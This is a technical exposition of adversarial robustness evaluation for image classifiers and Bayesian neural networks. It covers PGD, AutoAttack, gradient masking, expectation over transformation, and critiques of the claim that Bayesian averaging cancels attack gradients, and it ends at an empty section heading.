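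To see how much restarts could matter, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. Restarts can still help, as the table shows, because a small difference in loss can decide the label of an image near the decision boundary.

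In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't succeed more often, trying several step sizes, and using at least ten random starts. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite one case that took a million. They see little reason to limit the number of steps, since hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 but not 1,000. They also note that the basic iterative method is nearly identical to PGD apart from the random start, so reporting both is effectively testing one attack.

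The choice of loss is also important. Cross-entropy measures how little probability the true class has, not whether the predicted label is wrong. If the true class has a probability of 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the loss is 0.92 and the predicted label is right. If the true class has 0.48 and another class has 0.52, the loss is only 0.73 but the predicted label is wrong. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can therefore select a correctly classified input over an adversarial example. A margin loss, the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class, avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. PGD can use any differentiable objective, including the predictive entropy of a BNN, which some later attacks use.

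### What a failed search is worth

A single adversarial example proves that a model is vulnerable, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on that input. If an attack finds no adversarial example, there may be none, or the attack may have missed it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an asymmetry, since an attacker needs only one successful attack while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. In the MNIST table, 6.3% of the images withstood FGSM but not the strongest PGD attack, so an evaluator who stopped at FGSM would have wrongly counted them as robust.

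So a failed search does not prove that a model is robust, and it is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the search would have succeeded on a vulnerable model. Some methods do prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget around a given input. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that these methods usually needed networks designed for the purpose and could prove far less robustness than the best unproven defences appeared to have.

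Gradient masking is a common reason for a search to miss an adversarial example that exists. Athalye and colleagues say a defence masks gradients when it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples, and they call the gradients obfuscated when the defence's design makes masking inevitable. They found a way around each form of obfuscated gradients.

Some defences put a non-differentiable operation, such as rounding, in front of the network. The attacker runs the operation unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes, and the attacker can remove the chain with a change of variables. Still others add randomness, so the gradient from a single run is unreliable, and the attacker averages it over many runs at every step. Researchers have since found gradient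 masking in tests of BNNs too.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018. Their designers claimed, without proof, that they were robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets that the defenders had set. The accuracy of those six fell to between 0% and 9%. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy.

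An evaluator can check for signs of gradient masking. PGD should never do worse than FGSM, and a white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one. Random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples that PGD missed. A larger perturbation budget should produce more errors, and an unlimited one should produce an error on every input, because an attacker who can change each pixel by half its range can turn any image into the same grey square. If a result breaks one of these rules, something is wrong with the attack, but a model that passes every check may still mask its gradients.

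### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test whose results don't depend on how well the user tunes it. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, requires the user to choose only the number of steps. It starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, which is wide enough to cross the whole budget. In an attack of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 steps, and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has stopped improving. In the example with the bend, the search would bounce around at first because the step is too large, but repeated halving would bring it close to 0.25.

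To replace cross-entropy, they proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin between the true class and its strongest rival. The denominator removes the scale. Logits of 8, 5 and 2, with the first class correct, give −3/6 = −0.5, and so do logits of 80, 50 and 20. A model can therefore no longer hide its gradients by being extremely confident. The formula needs at least three classes, so it doesn't apply to a binary classifier.

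The loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks, average accuracy was 54.8% under the most reliable setting of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with DLR. The gap between the two losses was much larger for some models. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.5% with DLR.

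AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR, FAB, and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and, for 48 of them, found a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. In the one exception, the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of PGD, and the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

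The conjecture that no gradient attack does much better than PGD held up well for the networks of Mądry and colleagues, where AutoAttack reduced accuracy only to 44.0% on CIFAR-10 and 88.5% on MNIST. It did not hold for defences that had seemed robust when tested using PGD with cross-entropy loss.

### Watching the attack step by step

A robust accuracy records only how an attack ended. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the path of a PGD attack contains further information about robustness. The study trained a small convolutional network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured accuracy under 20-step PGD with three restarts:

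| Training | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Against PGD, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, Durgule recorded the loss at every step, the cosine between successive gradients, and the step at which the model first misclassified the image. The average loss rose similarly for the two adversarially trained models, ending at 0.39 and 0.44. Because their accuracies differ by 60 points, Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness.

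That comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the models score 73% and 75%, so their curves should be similar. The 60-point gap appears only at 0.2. The evidence that steady gradients are not a sign of a robust model is more convincing. At the first step, the average cosine was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, yet the second model was at least as robust at both budgets.

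The study found that the step of first failure separated the models best. This is partly true by construction, because robust accuracy counts the images that survive all 20 steps. The study used one small network on one dataset, which isn't enough to settle the question, and it didn't run AutoAttack.

### The standard test in 2026

The standard test of an image classifier in 2026 is AutoAttack rather than PGD alone. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool the RobustBench leaderboard currently uses, and *Auto-ART* (2026) gives the usual setting as CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. PGD is still used alongside AutoAttack as a check that needs less compute. For example, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports both, and uses ten-step PGD to compare robustness on training and test images. Some researchers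 shorten AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, which raises accuracies about half a percentage point above those on the leaderboard.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to ranking models at a single budget. When they varied the budget for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. They add that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case, so a high score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack.

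That error can be large when a defence gives every real class a dummy partner. Training steers attacked images towards the dummy of their true class, and the system then maps the dummy back to the real class, so its final answer is correct. AutoAttack only tries to make some other logit exceed that of the true class, and the easiest one to raise is the dummy's. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a loss that pushes down the true class and its dummy together. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of a leading defence of this type to 29.5%, compared with 58.6% under AutoAttack. More steps or restarts would not have exposed the weakness, because AutoAttack's objective can be met by raising the dummy's logit, which leaves the final answer correct.

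AutoAttack also needs changes before it can test a model that samples new weights for every prediction. For randomised classifiers, Croce and Hein average the gradient over 20 computations at every step. They leave out FAB, because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that the next random draw can undo them. In all nine tests of such classifiers, accuracy under this version was lower than the original papers reported, by more than ten percentage points in seven of them.

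## Why the attacks target the averaged prediction

FGSM and PGD use the gradient of a loss to change the input so that the loss increases. An ordinary network has one loss for each input, but a BNN has a different one for every posterior draw, so an attacker has to decide how to combine them.

Attacks target the averaged prediction largely because the model's label and its robust accuracy both depend on the averaged probabilities. An attacker who wants a wrong label has to change that average, and changing the predictions of a few posterior draws may not be enough.

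### Four objectives

Let $p_t$ be the probability that posterior draw $t$ gives to the true class, so that its cross-entropy loss is $\ell_t = -\log p_t$. Attacks on BNNs have used four objectives:

| Objective | What the attacker maximises |
|---|---|
| Loss of the averaged prediction | $-\log\big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\big)$ |
| Average loss | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ell_t$ |
| Loss of one random draw | $\ell_t$, usually with a new draw at every step |
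| Separate attacks | $\ell_t$ for each draw, each with its own perturbation |

Feng and colleagues recommend the loss of the averaged prediction, while Carbone and colleagues use the average loss to define the worst-case perturbation of a BNN. The two losses are identical for an ordinary network, but for a BNN their gradients can point in opposite directions.

### How much each draw counts

The gradient of the average loss is simple, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

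$$\nabla_x\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ell_t\Big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \nabla_x \ell_t .$$

Every draw's gradient has the same weight. For the loss of the averaged prediction, the chain rule gives $-\sum_t \nabla_x p_t \,/ \sum_s p_s$. Since $\ell_t = -\log p_t$, each $\nabla_x p_t$ equals $-p_t \nabla_x \ell_t$, and therefore

$$\nabla_x\Big(-\log \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big) = \sum_t \frac{p_t}{\sum_s p_s}\,\nabla_x \ell_t .$$

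Here the weight of each draw is proportional to the probability it still gives to the true class.

Take three logistic draws that give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, and suppose that their logits all have the same gradient. The loss gradient of a logistic draw is proportional to $1-p_t$, which is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.99 for the three draws. The loss of the averaged prediction multiplies these by $p_t$, which gives 0.09, 0.16 and 0.0099. As rounded shares of the total:

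| Probability of the true class | Share of the average-loss gradient | Share of the gradient for the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 4% |

The draw that gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 supplies 77% of the gradient of the average loss, but the attacker has almost nothing to gain from it. This draw already predicts the wrong class, and reducing its probability for the correct class to zero would lower the average probability by only 0.003.

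When the draws have equal logit gradients, both objectives still give FGSM the same step. The weights matter when the gradients point in different directions. Suppose that raising one feature by the full budget raises the logits of the 0.9 and 0.8 draws by 1 and lowers the logit of the 0.01 draw by 1, and that lowering the feature does the opposite. An attacker who follows the average loss raises the feature, because the 0.01 draw's weight of 0.99 is larger than the other two weights combined (0.1 + 0.2). This increases the average loss from 1.64 to 1.91, but it also improves the model's prediction, because the averaged probability of the true class goes up from 0.57 to 0.63.

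An attacker who tries to increase the loss of the averaged prediction lowers the feature instead. The averaged probability falls to 0.46, so the model predicts the wrong label, even though the average loss has dropped to 1.47.

Both objectives give little weight to a draw that assigns the right answer a probability near 1. At a probability of 0.9999, the weight is about 0.0001 for both. If every draw is like this, the gradient may vanish numerically, as it does for a single overconfident network.

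### What Jensen's inequality implies

The negative logarithm is convex, so Jensen's inequality applies:

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t -\log p_t .$$

The two sides are equal only if every draw gives the true class the same probability. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves the inequality for ensembles of classifiers, so the averaged prediction never has a higher cross-entropy than the members do on average. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) treat the gap between the two sides as a measure of diversity and write it as the average of $\log(\bar p/p_t)$, where $\bar p$ is the averaged probability. For the three draws above, the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.56 and the average loss is 1.64, so the gap is 1.08.

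An attacker can raise the average loss by lowering $\bar p$ or by spreading the draws apart, and the second need not change the predicted label. If the draw at 0.01 fell to one in a billion, the average loss would be 7.0, but the averaged probability would still be 0.57 and the predicted label would still be correct. By contrast, if the averaged prediction has a high loss, the average loss is at least as high.

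This is the sense in which Feng and colleagues call averaging the gradients a weaker attack when the loss is convex. The inequality compares two objectives at the same input. If an attacker could find the true maximum of each, maximising the loss of the averaged prediction directly would always raise that loss at least as much as maximising the other objective. A given run of PGD might not do better this way, because PGD can miss the maximum of either objective.

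The choice matters more when the draws disagree more. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of network ensembles applied to El Niño, found that the gap for cross-entropy grew along with the variance between members when the data differed from the training data.

In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the loss for a chosen wrong label. By the inequality, the loss of the averaged prediction can't exceed the average loss, so pushing down the average loss pushes both down. *CAAD 2018* (2018) uses this bound for a targeted attack on six image classifiers at once, and describes the attack as focusing on the classifiers that are hardest to fool. In the three logistic draws, for example, the wrong class has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.99, so the factors for the targeted average loss are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01. The draw that is already wrong therefore supplies less than 1% of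 the gradient.

If the loss is linear in the model's output, the average of the draws' losses equals the loss of their averaged prediction. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, give the example of the margin between the true class and one fixed wrong class. The equality can fail if each draw's margin uses that draw's own strongest wrong class, because that class may vary between draws.

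An attacker could also average the logits. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) wanted perturbations that would also fool classifiers outside the group they attacked. They tried averaging the logits, probabilities or losses of a group of ImageNet classifiers, and found that averaging logits worked best. For a BNN, however, averaged logits define a different model from the one under test. The logits of the three draws average −0.34, which gives the true class a probability of 0.42, so an attacker using them would conclude that the model misclassifies the input before any attack. The model actually classifies it correctly, because the predictive mean is 0.57.

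### The same split in regression

In regression, the usual loss is the squared error. If draw $t$ predicts $m_t$, the average prediction is $\bar m$ and the true value is $y$, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (m_t - y)^2 \;=\; (\bar m - y)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (m_t - \bar m)^2 .$$

The average squared loss is the squared error of the predictive mean plus the variance between the draws. This follows from writing $m_t - y$ as $(m_t - \bar m) + (\bar m - y)$ and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) gives the same result for ensembles.

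Suppose two draws predict 2 and 4 and the true value is 3, so the predictive mean is exactly right. One perturbation within the budget would move the predictions to 0 and 6, and another would move them to 4 and 6. An attacker who maximises the average squared error over the draws picks the first, because its average is 9, compared with 5 for the second. But the first perturbation leaves the predictive mean at 3, while the second would have moved it to 5.

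The attack still made the model much less certain, increasing the variance between draws from 1 to 9. But the model will look perfectly robust if an evaluator reports only the error of the predictive mean.

### Attacking every draw separately

Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, propose priors that shrink most of a network's weights towards zero. To test robustness, they ran FGSM separately on each of 100 posterior draws. They pooled the results to estimate the posterior probability that some allowed perturbation shifts the class probabilities by at least a set amount, and the posterior probability that some allowed perturbation changes the label.

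They trained small BNNs on 30 measurements of cell nuclei to predict whether a breast tumour was malignant. They classed an outcome as safe if the estimated probability of a label change was 0 and as unsafe if it was 1. With an ordinary Gaussian prior, 58% of outcomes were safe and 15% were unsafe. With one of their new priors, 76% were safe and 3% were unsafe.

These numbers describe individual networks in the posterior, each attacked with a perturbation designed for it alone. They don't measure the robust accuracy of the averaged prediction, because a real attacker has to submit one input to the whole model. For example, a model might average two networks drawn from the posterior and take a single input feature. Raising the feature cuts the first network's probability for the true class to 0.3 and leaves the second's at 0.95, while lowering it does the reverse. Separate attacks fool both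 networks, but the average is 0.625 in either case, so the model still predicts the correct label.

Pooled results can therefore make a BNN look more fragile than its predictions are. But if no perturbation within the budget could fool any draw, none could fool the averaged prediction, because the average can favour a wrong class only if at least one draw gives that class at least as much probability as the true one. FGSM can't establish that no draw can be fooled, because it tries only one perturbation per draw and may miss others that would succeed.

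### Expectation over transformation

The general method for attacking a model with random parts is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it to fool classifiers with physical objects. An adversarial image often stops working when the camera angle or lighting changes, so they looked for a surface pattern that would work across many such random changes. At each step, they took the mean loss over a batch of 40 renderings of the object under different conditions and followed its gradient. They 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting pattern, and a standard ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two.

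In their study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to classifiers whose predictions are random. One defence switched off units at random during prediction, and its designers had tested it against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues summed the gradients of 10 passes at every step and fixed a numerical fault, which reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

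For a BNN, the random weights take the place of the random camera angles. But the name EOT is used for both the average loss and the loss of the averaged prediction. The turtle attack maximised an average of log-probabilities, which is the average-loss form and a sensible choice for a targeted attack. The formula for random classifiers instead averages the classifier's output, and Feng and colleagues cite EOT as the source of the loss of the averaged prediction. A paper that reports using EOT on a BNN should therefore state whether it averaged before or after taking the logarithm.

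### How many draws an attack needs

The least compute-intensive attack on a BNN samples one new set of weights at each step of PGD. Averaged over the posterior, the gradient of one draw's loss equals the gradient of the average loss, so this attack is a noisy version of the average-loss attack. Extra steps can smooth out the noise but don't change the objective.

Noise in the gradients alone can make a BNN look more robust than it is. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, re-examined a BNN that combined Bayesian and adversarial training. On STL-10, a set of colour photographs, and with a budget of 0.07, its accuracy was 21.1% when PGD used one new draw per step. An ordinary adversarially trained network had 10.8%, so the BNN seemed about twice as robust. When Zimmermann averaged the gradients over several draws at each step, which reduced the noise but kept the average-loss objective,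 the BNN's accuracy fell to 8.6%.

The number of draws also changes the objective when the attacker targets the loss of the averaged prediction. With one draw, the objective is just the loss of a single random network. Suppose the posterior consists of only the three logistic networks above, with equal probability. The expected value of the attacker's objective is then 1.64 with one draw, 0.96 with two and about 0.59 with ten, while the exact loss of the averaged prediction is 0.56. An attack with too few draws is therefore partly an attack on the average loss, even if its code averages the probabilities first.

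Attacks commonly use ten draws per step. Feng and colleagues used ten and found no need for more, although they used 100 to measure accuracy. At ten draws per step, a 40-step attack takes 400 forward and backward passes for each input.

No fixed number of draws suits every model. Däubener and Fischer attacked several kinds of random networks using between 1 and 1,000 draws, and accuracy fell as the number of draws rose. They analyzed the angle between the attacker's perturbation and the direction that would do the most damage to the networks sampled for the prediction. This angle tends to be large when the gradients vary a lot between draws and their mean is short. A model with such gradients can look robust merely because the attacker used too few draws. To check for this, an evaluator can keep doubling the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.

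According to the same analysis, some mismatch remains even if the attacker uses unlimited draws, because the model samples new weights for its prediction. The number of draws in the prediction hardly mattered in the tests. On Fashion-MNIST, a BNN had 35.8% accuracy under attack when it predicted from one draw and 36.5% when it averaged 100.

The attacker should also take new posterior draws at every step. Athalye and colleagues examined a defence that resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of these random changes, and it kept 32.8% accuracy because the perturbation overfitted to that set. An attack that kept sampling new changes reduced accuracy to 0%. A perturbation can also overfit to a few fixed posterior draws, unless the model itself uses only those draws to predict.

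### The network at the mean weights

An attacker can avoid sampling by averaging the weights instead of the predictions. In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) set every weight to its posterior mean, ran FGSM on the resulting ordinary network, and tested the perturbed images on the full BNN. On MNIST, this attack was about as strong as FGSM with five posterior draws and took 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366. PGD on the mean-weight network did worse because its perturbations overfitted to a network that the BNN never uses for prediction.

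The network's output at the mean weights is not the predictive mean. For example, flipping the signs of both $a$ and $b$ in a network that computes $a\tanh(bx)$ leaves the function unchanged, so a posterior might contain $(a,b) = (2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$ in equal parts. Both draws give the same output, which is therefore also their average, but the mean weights are $(0,0)$, which give an output of zero for every input. Using the mean weights is more reasonable when an approximate posterior covers only one cluster of similar solutions, as in Däubener and colleagues' experiments with variational inference.

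Attacking the mean-weight network is useful as an extra check. *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness* (2021) attacks BNNs using expected gradients over the posterior, but also runs PGD on the mean-weight network in case the expected gradient is zero near the test points.

### One output vector

Attacking the averaged prediction is also practical, because standard attack software requires a function that takes an input and returns one vector of class scores. Averaging the draws' probabilities turns a BNN into such a function, so FGSM, PGD or AutoAttack can run on it almost as they would on an ordinary network.

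Attack software usually expects logits and applies the softmax function to turn them into probabilities, but a BNN has already applied softmax to each draw before averaging. Feng and colleagues warn that a second softmax makes the probabilities more uniform and weakens the attack, a fault they found in several published tests. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 for the true class into $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$. The evaluator can avoid the problem by giving the software the logarithms of the averaged probabilities, which softmax turns back into the same probabilities.

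### What the predictive mean contains

In classification, the averaged probabilities are the whole posterior predictive distribution (PPD) of the label, so an attack that changes them can also change the PPD's entropy. The phrase "attacking the predictive mean" can be misleading here because it can suggest that the attack moves the centre of a distribution and leaves its spread alone.

The standard attack is narrow because its objective, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the true class. Suppose an attack on a ten-class model brings that probability close to zero. The other nine classes might share the rest equally, with a predictive entropy of about 2.2, or one of them might have nearly all of it, with an entropy near zero. The attacker's loss is the same in both cases, and so is the robust accuracy. But a model that abstains when its predictive entropy is high would abstain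 in the first case and give a confident wrong answer in the second. An attacker needs a different objective to distinguish between the two.

The loss used in the standard attack also doesn't measure disagreement between the draws. For the two pairs of draws compared earlier (50/50 twice, and 99/1 with 1/99), the loss of the averaged prediction is the same, 0.693. The average of the draws' separate losses is 0.693 for the first pair and 2.31 for the second, but disagreement raises this average whether or not the label changes.

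In regression, the predictive mean and variance are separate quantities. The two draws from the earlier example predict 2 and 4 with a noise variance of 1, which gives a mean of 3 and a total variance of 2. A perturbation that moves the predictions to 7 and 9 raises the mean to 8 and leaves the variance at 2, so the model is wrong by a wide margin but its uncertainty is unchanged. If the perturbation moves them to 3 and 13 instead, the variance rises to 26, but an attack on the predictive mean scores the two results equally because the mean is again 8.

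## The claim that Bayesian averaging defeats gradient attacks

FGSM and PGD both need a gradient direction to follow. If the gradients of different posterior draws point in opposite directions, they may cancel when an attacker averages them, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that this happens in any BNN that is large enough and has enough data. Several later papers treated the robustness of BNNs as established, until Feng and colleagues re-examined the experiments behind it.

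### Why the gradients should cancel

Carbone and colleagues start by assuming that the data lie on a smooth surface, called the data manifold, that has fewer dimensions than the space around it. MNIST images, for example, have 784 pixels, but digits make up only a tiny part of the space of all possible 784-pixel images.

They also assume a fully trained network with practically unlimited size and data. Earlier results on gradient descent imply that such a network reaches zero loss everywhere on the manifold. The loss then stays at zero as an input moves along the manifold, so any gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. A gradient attack has to push the image in that direction, towards inputs unlike anything in the training data. If the data filled the whole space, no such direction would exist, and gradient attacks would fail even on an ordinary network.

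Off the manifold, the training data leave the network's behaviour open. Carbone and colleagues prove that if one perfectly fitted network has the off-manifold gradient $v$ at some input, another network makes the same predictions on the manifold and has the gradient $-v$ at that input. Under a flat prior, networks that fit the data equally well are equally probable. From this they conclude that the opposite gradients cancel:

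$$\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\big[\nabla_x L(x, y;\, w)\big] = 0$$

for almost every $x$ on the manifold. FGSM, which takes the sign of this average, would return the image unchanged.

For example, a pixel in the corner of an MNIST image is zero in every training image. The network multiplies it by a set of weights, but the product is always zero, so the data carry no information about those weights. Their posterior is the same as their prior, which is usually symmetric around zero. If brightening the corner slightly raises the score for a 7 in one posterior draw, flipping the signs of those weights gives an equally probable draw in which it lowers the score by the same amount. On average, a slight brightening has no effect.

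An ordinary network lacks this protection because training never updates the weights on a pixel that is always zero. Those weights keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them, and an attacker can exploit them.

### A gap in the proof

For most directions off the manifold, the symmetry is less obvious than for a black pixel. Carbone and colleagues proved that a network with the opposite gradient exists, but not that the posterior gives the two gradients equal weight. Without equal weight, the gradients need not average to zero. A reviewer of their paper objected that they had not shown the expected gradient to be zero.

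Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the 2020 step as a conjecture and prove it under more specific assumptions. They use the fact that a BNN with independent Gaussian priors turns into a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. After training on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, its mean prediction is a weighted sum

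$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, K(x, x_i),$$

where the kernel $K$ measures the similarity between two inputs and the $c_i$ depend only on the training data.

Suppose that $K(x, x_i) = g(x \cdot x_i)$ for some smooth function $g$, and that the data manifold is a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. Let $v$ be a direction at right angles to it. The slope of the mean prediction along $v$ is

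$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0,$$

because every training input lies in the subspace, so every $v \cdot x_i$ is zero. The kernels of infinitely wide BNNs also depend on $x \cdot x$, but this adds nothing to the slope, since $v \cdot x$ is zero too. Moving straight off the manifold therefore doesn't change the mean prediction to first order. Individual draws can still have steep slopes in that direction, and Bortolussi and colleagues stress that only the average vanishes.

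### How close real networks come to the assumptions

The 2022 proof replaces the flat prior with the Gaussian priors that people use in practice. It also needs less data than the 2020 argument, because the off-manifold slope vanishes for a training set of any size. Unlimited data are needed only to make the slope along the manifold vanish. A network trained on finite data has some loss on new images, and an attacker can increase that loss by, for example, making a 4 look more like a 9.

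The assumption of a linear subspace is much less realistic. A linear subspace that contains two images also contains their sum, but the sum of a 3 and a 7 doesn't look like a digit. Bortolussi and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect, but do not prove, that the cancellation holds approximately on curved manifolds, because many kernels give most weight to nearby training points and a small patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat.

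They tested the effect of width on a problem with two features, where all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. For BNNs sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and a noise setting of 0.4, the average slope off the line was 0.056 with 16 hidden neurons, 0.061 with 64 and 0.013 with 512. Ordinary networks of the same sizes had slopes of 0.434, 0.261 and 0.123. So the draws' slopes largely cancel in a problem built to fit the theorem. The same measurement is impossible on MNIST, because the images have hundreds of features and nobody can write down the manifold they lie on.

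The exact posterior also can't be computed in practice, and the reviewer who found the gap in the proof asked whether the HMC samples really followed it. Carbone and colleagues' largest HMC network had about 1.8 million parameters, well above the few hundred thousand that Feng and colleagues give as HMC's practical limit. Carbone and colleagues say they have no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to the limiting case.

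### Zero slope and safety

Even an exactly zero gradient would not rule out adversarial examples, because the gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the starting point, and an adversarial example can lie anywhere within the perturbation budget.

Suppose one input feature is always zero in the data, and an attacker may change it by any $d$ between −1 and 1. In a two-class problem, two equally probable draws give the true class logits of $2 + 4d$ and $2 - 4d$. At $d = 0$, both give it a probability of 0.88, and their gradients cancel. At $d = 1$, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.12. The second draw alone would misclassify the input, but the average is 0.56, so the model's label is still correct. The average stays above one half for every $d$, so cancellation gives real protection here.

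If the logits are instead curved, say $2 + 4d - 5d^2$ and $2 - 4d - 5d^2$, the gradients at $d = 0$ still cancel exactly. But at $d = 1$ the logits are 1 and −7, which gives the true class an average probability of 0.37, so the model misclassifies the input. FGSM would miss this error because it starts where the slope is zero. PGD with a random start would find it easily, because the loss keeps rising from any non-zero start to the nearer end of the budget.

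Assuming zero loss is also a problem because it can make the loss gradient vanish without any averaging. With squared error, the gradient is $2(f(x) - y)\,\nabla_x f(x)$, which is zero wherever the prediction $f(x)$ equals $y$, even if a tiny change to $x$ would ruin the prediction. Another reviewer of the 2020 paper suggested a shorter derivation based partly on this fact. With cross-entropy, the gradient likewise shrinks to zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1. The 2022 theorem avoids the problem because it concerns the slope of the network's output instead of the loss.

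### When random noise beats PGD

Carbone and colleagues attacked BNNs with a budget of 0.1, using 500 test images and gradients averaged over 250 posterior draws. PGD ran for 15 steps. For comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

| Data and inference | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
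| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished, making the attacks ineffective.

By the same numbers, PGD overestimated the network's robustness. Every random perturbation was within the attacker's budget. On MNIST with HMC, the network misclassified 75 of the 500 images under random signs and 15 under PGD, so PGD missed an error within the budget on at least 60 images. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 85%. It may be far lower, since a single random guess is about the weakest attack there is. In the linear classifier with 1,000 weights, for example, random signs had almost no effect, while FGSM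 with the same budget changed the label.

The experiment also had no ordinary network for comparison, as a reviewer pointed out, so it could not show that averaging made the BNNs more robust.

Carbone and colleagues also found evidence for cancellation in the average gradient for 1,000 test images. Its entries shrank as they added draws, settling near zero at about 100. Some of this shrinkage would occur even if the underlying mean were not zero, because averaging 100 independent draws cuts random variation to a tenth.

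They also compared more than 1,000 networks with different settings. The more accurate HMC networks changed their predictions less under FGSM, whereas the more accurate ordinary networks tended to change theirs more. But this measure can't distinguish robustness from gradient masking, because a masked gradient also leaves the predictions unchanged. The plots also can't show which kind of network is more robust overall, because the attack budget was different for each kind.

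### Attacks that do not use the gradient

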